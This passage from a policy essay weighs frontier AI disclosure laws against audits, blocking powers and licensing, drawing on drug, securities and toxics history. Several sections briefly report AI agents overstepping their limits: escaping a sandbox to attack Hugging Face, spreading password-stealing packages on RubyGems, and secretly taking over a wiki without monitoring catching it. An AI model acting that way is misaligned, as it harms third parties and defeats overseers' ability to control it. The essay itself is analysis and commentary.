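| Incident | The legal difficulty | Reported to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flood RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some meant to steal passwords | Whether it was a "serious cybersecurity breach" | No |
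| Breach of an Australian government health portal | The same | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The same, and whether the law covers an unreleased model | Yes |
| Agents take over a disused German wiki for two months and post about 18,000 messages | No proven harm, so no clear category or deadline | Yes, on an undisclosed date |

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, which is a deeper problem than a narrow definition. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the agents in the wiki incident, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the regulators' had caught them.

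SB 53 even gives companies a reason not to investigate risks. Large developers send the state summaries of internal risks, but these cover only the assessments they choose to carry out, so a developer that investigates less has less to report.

The best free-market reply is that most of these problems come from bad drafting, which legislators can fix while still relying on disclosure. LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 support this. They would replace difficult judgements about deception and risk with a list of observable events, such as a theft of unreleased model weights, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's controls. Developers would have to report these events even if they caused no harm, and even if the model was too small to count as a frontier model. Even OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according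 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Some of LawAI's amendments go further. They would require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which is a standard for how companies operate, and would let the state compel records and testimony. These measures would address the wiki problem better than a longer list of reportable events, but they would take more control away from companies than disclosure does.

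Free-market analysts could also turn to ordinary criminal law. If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LawAI thinks there is an argument for applying that law to developers whose agents hack other companies, though a court would have to decide what it means for a company to intend something its agents did without instructions.

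### A danger the company has already found

ARI's most serious criticism is that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already in use. This is slightly overstated, because a company must provide any safeguard it promises in its framework, although it can change the framework. Anthropic restricted Mythos by choice, and SB 53 would have required the restriction only if Anthropic's framework did.

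Free-market analysts can point out that no company in any of these incidents judged a model too dangerous and released it anyway. Doing so would be a reckless business decision, because victims would have the company's own risk report as evidence and a jury could easily find negligence. The threat of such a lawsuit is probably enough to restrain a company with a lot to lose when the danger is likely to produce identifiable victims. It is a weaker restraint when the damage would exceed the company's assets, which is the case that worries safety advocates most.

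Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to an index cited by KQED from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Those are the promises that would have stopped a dangerous release under SB 53.

The government can still intervene under older laws, as it did against Fable, but Bullock sees that episode as a reason to pass new legislation. A free-market analyst could agree without supporting licensing, because a narrow emergency power that required a hearing would restrict companies less than another unexplained letter.

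### Amodei's reasons for going further

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 because Dario Amodei thought it was too early for anything more specific. His June 2026 essay cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they have become hard to manage. Disclosure was meant to supply evidence for narrow rules later. By June, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. He called Mythos perhaps the most emblematic evidence of those risks.

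Mythos supports part of this argument. Its hacking ability is a concrete danger that testers can measure, which weakens the objection that officials wouldn't know what to look for. But Amodei also wants tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting by themselves may not be far behind. These were forecasts, and someone who demands proof of harm had no reason to accept them in June.

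Stronger evidence of loss of control emerged within weeks. KQED reports that an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system in April, but a researcher had challenged it to do that. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to leave the sandbox.

Mythos is weaker evidence that disclosure failed. Anthropic found the danger and restricted the model without any law requiring it to, and a free-market analyst can fairly call that a success for voluntary restraint. Amodei's argument therefore has to be about the next developer, which may be less careful or more desperate for revenue. That fear is reasonable, and SB 53 offers little protection against such a company, but a test of Mythos can't confirm a prediction about how companies will behave.

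Amodei's remedy also wouldn't address all the dangers. A power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during testing. Compulsory testing could even create more chances to escape unless it came with containment rules. Amodei's proposal includes security standards, but he describes them mainly as protection against people stealing a model.

### Audits, blocking powers or a ban

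Safety advocates disagree about what to add to disclosure. Bullock is among those who mainly want audits. He approves of SB 53's light touch, but would let federal officials set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and write rules for auditors. One of his reasons is that government needs practice. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within ten years, or even two, federal officials will have to regulate it, and they can't learn how in a few months. This argument poses a problem for free-market analysts, who want proof of harm before government builds an office to deal with it.

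Audits don't guarantee that companies will act on the findings. Bullock noticed this gap in the June draft of the federal bill and asked for clearer enforcement powers, so his group is not sharply distinct from the next one.

Other advocates, including ARI and Amodei, want government to be able to stop a dangerous model, though ARI's memo asks only for emergency powers. Newsom has moved towards this position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study measures including the kind of "kill switch" he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November, and Newsom's office summarises them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release,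 and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Because these rules would start with training, they might have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The legislature hasn't enacted the recommendations.

A smaller group wants a ban or an indefinite pause, as in the bill from Sanders and Casar. Audits and blocking powers work only if somebody can recognise a dangerous model. Anyone who thinks no test can yet do this reliably has a reason to prefer a ban, and will find an auditor's approval no more reassuring than a company's report. Amodei accepts that models may one day resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes and need stricter control, but he doesn't want legislators to regulate on that basis now.

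### Which rule restricts least, and which protects enough?

Free-market analysts look for the rule that restricts companies least, while safety advocates look for one that reduces the risk enough. The two tests overlap, because Ross's rule also requires the chosen option to protect people well enough. A disclosure law that leaves the risk too high fails that requirement, however little it restricts companies.

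Two people can apply Ross's rule correctly and choose different laws. Suppose they agree that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe should be no more than 10 in 100,000, and that disclosure would cut the risk by 30%, disclosure with audits by 60%, and disclosure with audits and a blocking power by 95%. They disagree only about how high the risk is now.

| Yearly risk with no new rule (chances in 100,000) | With disclosure | With audits too | With a blocking power too | Least restrictive adequate rule |
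|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 | Disclosure |
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 1 | Disclosure and audits |
| 100 | 70 | 40 | 5 | Disclosure, audits and a blocking power |

At 10 or below, they would need no new rule. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of about eight, and informed people disagree about the real risk by more than that. They also have little evidence for the percentages, since Illinois's compulsory audits don't begin until 2028. These are factual questions, and better evidence could bring the two sides closer.

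Evidence can't settle how much risk is acceptable or what to do while the facts are missing. The Institute for Justice's procedure is to recommend no new rule until someone has proved a present harm. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, wanted rules to cover any model that could be dangerous, before anyone knows whether it is.

A free-market analyst who insists on proof has particular reason to want good incident reporting, because if developers don't have to report events like the RubyGems attack, the proof may exist only in their own files.

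## The argument that disclosure rules grow into licensing

Better incident reporting would give free-market analysts the proof of harm they ask for, but it would also give legislators a reason to regulate more strictly. Some analysts therefore distrust even mild disclosure rules. They expect legislators to use each report to justify a slightly stricter law, until developers need government permission to release a model.

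If they are right, staff time is the smallest part of a disclosure law's cost. In the earlier example of a large developer, disclosure cost $1 million a year and a 60-day licensing delay cost $300 million. A disclosure law that raised the chance of such a licensing rule by one percentage point would add $3 million a year in expected costs, three times the cost of disclosure itself. If the law instead made licensing one point less likely, the company's expected costs would fall by a net $2 million a year.

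### Who fears it

Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 before it passed as the first step down "an onerous slippery slope". OpenAI warned legislators that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That law at first required public agencies to study the environmental effects of their own projects and publish the results. In 1972 the state's supreme court extended it to private projects that need a permit, and opponents of new housing have used it ever since to delay construction with lawsuits. The comparison is apt, but in 2025 the legislature finally exempted most housing in built-up areas, which shows that even an entrenched reporting law can be narrowed.

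In May 2026, when President Trump was about to sign an order setting up voluntary government tests of new models, David Sacks told him that the tests would work as de facto licensing and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Kahn (2026) repeats this account from Politico in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, and adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied Trump. After Trump signed a revised order in June, Sacks assured people who feared it "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'" that the order forbade any new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

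Free-market institutes see the same danger in smaller provisions. Under the June draft of the federal bill, Congress's auditors would study whether open-source models need more safeguards. The Cato Institute called this "facially harmless" but thought it could signal that Congress was willing to regulate open-source developers. The R Street Institute worries more about states copying one another. Its *AI Policy Contagion* describes how a California rule on labelling AI-generated content spread to New York, Florida and Virginia, even though Governor Newsom had asked his legislature to fix the rule before it took effect.

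Some people who want more regulation agree with the prediction. A Lawfare essay that supported the voluntary tests conceded that they could become "a template for a mandatory scheme". *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, goes further. It calls a Senate bill on compulsory evaluations "a great first step", partly because the bill would set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development. An analyst who suspects that safety advocates see mild rules as a step towards strict ones can quote them saying so, but advocates' hopes are weak evidence of what legislators will do.

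### How one rule could lead to another

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, examined this kind of argument in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). In his account, a slope exists when adopting policy A, which may be acceptable in itself, materially raises the chance that other people will later adopt policy B. He thought such slopes were real but not inevitable, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how A would bring B about. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

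1. Reports supply evidence for stricter rules.
2. The office that receives the reports seeks more power.
3. Companies that already comply come to favour rules that burden their rivals.
4. The law covers more companies over time.
5. In a crisis, officials turn the reporting channel into a means of control.

According to this argument, a disclosure law makes licensing more likely than it would otherwise be. One strong mechanism would be enough to support that claim. Showing that a stricter law came later does not establish it, because the stricter law might have passed anyway.

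SB 53 provides for yearly incident summaries and yearly recommendations on definitions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and these give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the law. In principle, a year without accidents is an argument for repeal, but legislators are more likely to hold a hearing about an accident than about the absence of one. Volokh also described an effect in which people take the existence of a law as a sign that the government ought to regulate the subject.

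This premise is plausible, but it is a weak objection by free-market standards. If the reports show that disclosure isn't working, Ross's own method leads to a stricter rule. Disclosure creates a harmful ratchet only if legislators respond to frightening reports and ignore reassuring ones.

Friedman and his followers expect agencies to try to expand their role. The June draft would have encouraged this directly because, according to the Cato Institute, it told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to identify gaps in its legal authority. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office might in time ask for more powers too.

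So far the offices have been weak. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos and couldn't communicate with other agencies, so agencies that want power evidently don't always get it. The Cato Institute saw an advantage in a better-funded CAISI, since officials who understand the technology may propose more careful rules. An office without that expertise could be more dangerous to developers than one with it, if its staff refuse whatever they can't assess.

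**The companies.** OpenAI's record fits this premise in part. It fought SB 53 in 2025. By June 2026 it had published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It later asked California to toughen SB 53 and endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which includes compulsory audits. Anthropic went from supporting disclosure to asking for a power to block models. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reports in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also warned that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies, according to the newsletter Project Liberty.

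The order of events fits the argument less well. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, before any American state had a frontier disclosure law, and it has since backed milder rules. A company may also want a federal statute for reasons unrelated to a disclosure law it already obeys, such as because it dislikes complying with several state laws or because it saw what happened to Fable.

A disclosure law can come to cover more developers without anyone amending its threshold. A developer that used 10²⁵ operations on its latest model and doubles that amount every year will cross a threshold of 10²⁶ in about three years and four months. Volokh called one relevant mechanism "small-change tolerance", in which people who would fight a large change let a series of small ones pass because no single step seems worth the trouble. But each newly covered company is also a potential opponent, so a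 law that covers hundreds of start-ups will have more opponents than one that covers eight large developers.

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of how crises expand government in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government took on new powers during the world wars and the Depression, then gave up many of them when the emergency ended, but never all. Each crisis therefore left government with more authority than it would have had on its earlier path. People had also become used to the new powers, which made them easier to revive.

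Higgs thought that whether a crisis expands government depends on the ideology of the officials in charge. The depression of the 1890s was severe, but the federal government grew little because its leaders believed it shouldn't interfere. On this account, a disclosure law matters in a crisis mainly if it has changed what people think government may do, or has made stricter control easier.

Volokh's example of the second effect is a city that installs street cameras and can then add face recognition at little extra cost. To move to licensing, a government that already has a list of frontier developers, a contact at each one and a test for dangerous abilities needs only to ban the release of models that fail. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw this in Trump's June order, which disclaims licensing but builds the "scaffolding" for a compulsory regime, namely a benchmark for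 identifying models that have crossed a dangerous threshold.

### Drugs, securities and toxic chemicals

American drug law is the most worrying precedent. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly regulated labels. Medicine makers had to declare ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine, and could not lie about what a bottle contained, but they did not have to show that the medicine was safe. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not forbid false claims that a medicine could cure a disease. Congress banned fraudulent claims the next year.

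The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of the bureau that had enforced the act, began campaigning for a stronger law in 1933. It exhibited dangerous products that it had no power to ban. Congress argued over the proposals for five years. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the label would have been legal if the company had called it a solution.

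In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could go ahead if officials raised no objection within a fixed period, normally 60 days, so officials could block a drug but companies did not yet need a full licence. Congress changed this in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. From then on a company needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to prove that its drug worked, which completed a move from labelling rules to licensing that had taken 56 years.

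Three of the five mechanisms operated here. The FDA collected evidence, asked for more power, and got it after a disaster. But an earlier law suggests that Congress might have reached licensing without first requiring labels. In 1901, a contaminated diphtheria medicine killed 13 children in St. Louis. Congress responded the next year by requiring makers of vaccines and similar products to hold a federal licence. It did so without first passing a national disclosure law, four years before the labelling act.

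Securities regulation moved in the opposite direction, from licensing toward disclosure. A 1911 Kansas law let officials block the sale of shares they considered unfair to investors, and many other states copied it. Congress chose disclosure when it passed its own law in 1933, after the stock market crash. Companies had to publish detailed, audited facts about themselves, but no federal official would decide whether their shares were a good investment. The act also made it illegal to tell buyers that the government had approved the shares.

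The rules have become much heavier since. The Securities and Exchange Commission, created in 1934, can hold up a sale if the disclosures are incomplete or misleading. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, a 2002 law set up a board to oversee auditors and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. Yet federal officials still don't judge whether an investment is good enough to sell. In 1996 Congress also stopped the states from making that judgment about shares on the main national exchanges, which reduced licensing even as disclosure rules grew.

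The Toxics Release Inventory also began with a disaster. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and a smaller leak in West Virginia followed in 1985. In 1986, Congress required American factories to publish how much of each listed chemical they released. The early figures strengthened the case for tougher federal rules on toxic air pollution, which Congress passed in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994 and later added industries such as mining and electricity generation. It relaxed some reporting requirements in 2006, but Congress restored them in 2009. Disclosure therefore expanded and helped justify stricter rules, but the inventory never became a licensing system for factories.

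| | Drugs | Securities | Toxic releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First federal rule | Labels, 1906 | Published, audited facts, 1933 | Yearly release figures, 1986 |
| What readers could do | Avoid some ingredients | Refuse to buy, or pay less | Put pressure on a local factory |
| Who suffered when disclosure failed | Patients, often children | Investors, financially | Workers and neighbours |
| Other strict rules nearby | Few for ordinary medicines | State approval laws | Pollution permits under other laws |
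| Later direction | Approval before sale | More disclosure and auditing | More disclosure, with stricter rules elsewhere |

The regimes differed most in what people could do with the information. An investor who reads about a company's debts can buy something else, but a parent in 1937 could have read the whole label on a medicine bottle and still poisoned a child. The toxics inventory is closer to drug labelling in this respect, since neighbours can't simply avoid the pollution. Factories already needed permits under other laws, though, and legislators who wanted stricter control could tighten those requirements.

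Frontier AI looks more like drugs than securities. A hospital or the victim of a pandemic can do little with a developer's safety report, and the harm could be sudden, physical and easy to televise. There is also no permit system for models that could absorb the pressure for stricter rules. These are reasons to take the ratchet argument more seriously for AI than its record in other fields suggests. But three cases are too few to estimate a probability, especially when their outcomes are already known.

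### What later laws added to SB 53

According to AEI's October report, all three state laws are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The additions to these three elements show how far legislators have moved since September 2025. Most details in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum, but those on the FRONTIER Act come from the bill's July text.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
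|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately | $1 million a day |
| Filings on ownership | None | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Compulsory audit | None | None | Compliance | Compliance and adequacy | Compliance, plus adequacy for the largest |
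| Official power to suspend a model | None | None | None | None | In an emergency |
| Status | Law | Law | Law | Replaced | Pending |

RAISE added the least. It shortened a deadline, raised a fine, created some filings and gave a state agency authority to write rules. It also lacks the whistleblower protection in SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes incident reporting as the law's more prescriptive part. It infers that regulators otherwise care less about dictating how a company achieves safety than about whether the company can show that it has considered the risks.

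The history of RAISE fits the ratchet argument poorly. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Governor Hochul then had it rewritten to resemble California's law. SB 53 apparently gave opponents of the stricter bill a moderate model, so a disclosure law seems to have made New York's regulation milder.

Illinois is better evidence for the argument, because its legislators started from the same disclosure rules and added a different kind of instrument. The FRONTIER Act would go further by adding adequacy audits and a power to suspend models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release. An order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary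 could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* calls this power "unique", which implies that it did not come from the disclosure laws.

Other bills do not show a steady move toward stricter rules. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained the kill switch from SB 1047. A Michigan bill would require audits but was not close to passing in June, and a Massachusetts bill leaves them optional. Virginia considered licensing auditors but settled for a study. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but agreed to pause enforcement after xAI sued and the Justice Department intervened. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), legislators were replacing the law with a narrower one by June.

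None of the three state laws requires anyone's approval before a release. SB 1047, a strict proposal, came before all of them. SB 53 was weaker, and state rules then became stricter again, though not as strict as SB 1047. A ratchet predicts the tightening after SB 53 but not the earlier loosening from SB 1047 to SB 53.

### Did disclosure cause the turn of 2026?

Federal policy changed faster than state law. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, ending a federal disclosure mandate that had required developers to report their safety tests to the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing frontier models, and his administration then forced one of them off the market.

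One explanation is that disclosure had made further regulation easier. By 2026, developers were publishing safety frameworks, legislators had settled on a definition of a frontier model, and officials were used to asking developers what they were building. The federal bills support this explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft was "not starting from scratch" and closely followed the state laws. Ball likewise wanted to use the developers' published frameworks as the starting point for a national standard.

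Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* gives the rival explanation that a sufficiently capable model forces a national security response, whatever officials believed beforehand. Trump's administration was about as hostile to AI regulation as safety advocates could have feared, yet it changed course within two months of Mythos.

Most of the evidence on the June restrictions favours the second explanation. Officials could have imposed them without SB 53. Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do, though no law required it to. The government's concern about Fable came from Amazon's researchers, not from a report filed under SB 53. The order to cut off foreign users relied on export-control powers from 2018, which predate every frontier disclosure law. The administration had also spent much of the previous year trying to displace state AI laws, so it is unlikely to have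 been following their example.

Sacks's warning about voluntary testing has held up better. He predicted in May that it would become de facto licensing, and by late June OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. But this supports a narrower claim than the one about disclosure laws. A programme that gives officials access to a model before its release is already close to letting them block it, unlike a law that makes the company publish a document on release day, when the model is already out.

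The turn therefore seems to have had two causes. Mythos explains the timing and the restrictions on Fable, while the state disclosure laws explain much of the wording of the bills that followed. Illinois's SB 315 is harder to attribute. The legislature approved it within weeks of Mythos, but legislators in California and New York had already tried to require outside evaluation in 2025, so the demand for audits was older than the model.

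Ball thinks the people who feared disclosure made things worse. Seven months before his June essay, a leaked draft of an executive order had called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion". He describes a group of officials and allies who saw the state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the danger they addressed. In his view, their advice left government with no standard to apply when the danger became obvious. The investor Marc Andreessen blamed the crackdown on people who had warned about the risks. Ball answered that those people had wanted government to learn early so that it wouldn't overreact later.

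This reverses the ratchet, because disclosure would then make licensing less likely. Both effects could be real. The figures here are invented:

| Chance that licensing follows | No disclosure law | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| If there is a crisis | 60% | 40% |
| If there is no crisis | 1% | 5% |

If the chance of a crisis is 10%, a disclosure law raises the overall chance of licensing from about 7% to 8.5%, because the ratchet outweighs Ball's effect. If the chance of a crisis is 20%, the law lowers the chance of licensing from 12.8% to 12%, because Ball's effect is slightly larger. The two effects cancel out when the chance of a crisis is one in six. An analyst therefore has more reason to fear disclosure laws if they think a serious AI emergency is unlikely, and a reason to want them now if they expect one soon.

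Ball's claim has not been properly tested. California's disclosure law had been in force for three months when Anthropic released Mythos, and confidential reports under the law went to Sacramento, not Washington. The White House might have acted just as abruptly even with better information. Ball also worked on the policy he criticises, though he admits he should have countered the bad advice more forcefully.

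### Four brakes on expansion

A free-market analyst who accepts disclosure rules but fears they will lead to licensing can try to get a limit written into the law. Analysts and legislators have proposed four such limits.

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless Congress renews it, which puts the burden on the people who want to keep it. The June draft applied a three-year limit to most of its main provisions, and the FRONTIER Act dropped it. The Cato Institute was uneasy about the limit. It feared that exposing a complicated system to "volatile political winds" every few years would deny developers the stable rules they need. The limit also covered preemption, so developers' protection from state laws would have expired along with their federal duties.

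Temporary laws often outlive their deadlines. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, proposed a time-limited ban on new AI rules and cited two precedents. Congress passed a temporary ban on certain internet taxes in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. In 2004 it restricted the regulation of commercial human spaceflight for eight years, and the restriction now runs until 2028. Thierer presents both as successes, but they also suggest that Congress would probably renew a disclosure law that companies had adapted to. A sunset clause is most useful when it forces a real review, for example by requiring an independent account of what the reports revealed.

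A federal law preempting state AI laws could stop the spread that R Street describes, in which states add to one another's rules. Lawsuits can remove only one state law at a time. But the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then ordered several agencies to take steps towards preemption by 11 March 2026, and Jung found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

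Preemption can also block other state rules but miss licensing. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, doesn't include licensing in its list of the state duties that the FRONTIER Act would displace. Unless a court read the clause broadly, the bill would have the same gap as Ball's draft act. Preemption also doesn't restrain federal officials, who imposed the only ban so far.

For now the president's veto may be a stronger check than either. Londoño counts on it to keep any bill from the new Congress moderate. But that works only while the president opposes stricter rules, and Trump has already changed his mind about frontier AI once.

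SB 53 lets officials recommend new definitions but leaves the decision to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Both limits on rulemaking weaken the premise that coverage will widen, and the first also slows a new office's efforts to expand its role. But they make the law harder to update as the technology changes, and the Center for Data Innovation argues that the legal definition of the frontier should change with it. A compromise would be to let officials propose changes that take effect only if the legislature approves them by a fixed date.

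Limits on thresholds are of little use if officials can rewrite the duties. The FRONTIER Act would let officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so they could expand the duties considerably without changing any threshold. An analyst who fears that disclosure rules will grow into licensing should want the bill to specify what those requirements may cover.

**A bar on prior approval** would forbid officials to make a release depend on their permission, whereas the other brakes slow the growth of regulation in general. Sacks described a clause in Trump's order as such a bar, but it says only that the order itself doesn't authorise licensing. The Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement on Fable under a different law. An effective bar would have to cover every federal power, including export controls, and be in a statute, because a president can revoke an order.

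Volokh's account suggests why this could also help supporters of disclosure. He observed that gun owners who fear confiscation have less reason to fight registration if courts firmly protect their right to own a gun. Similarly, a developer would have less reason to fight a reporting rule if it knew licensing was ruled out. An ordinary statute ruling out licensing would give weaker protection than a constitutional right, since the next Congress could repeal it, but supporters of licensing would at least have to win a public vote in Congress.

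A complete bar on licensing would probably not survive the first real emergency. Drafters could include an exception for imminent danger, with the safeguards that the Center for American Progress wants for any restriction on a model, such as court review. If the statute made that exception the only way to restrict a domestic release, officials could not restrict one by sending an unexplained letter. The FRONTIER Act has the emergency power but not a general bar on licensing. Safety advocates who mainly want audits would lose nothing if a bar were added. Those who want government approval before every dangerous release would have to oppose it, and free-market analysts would then know which of their critics regard disclosure as a first step toward licensing.
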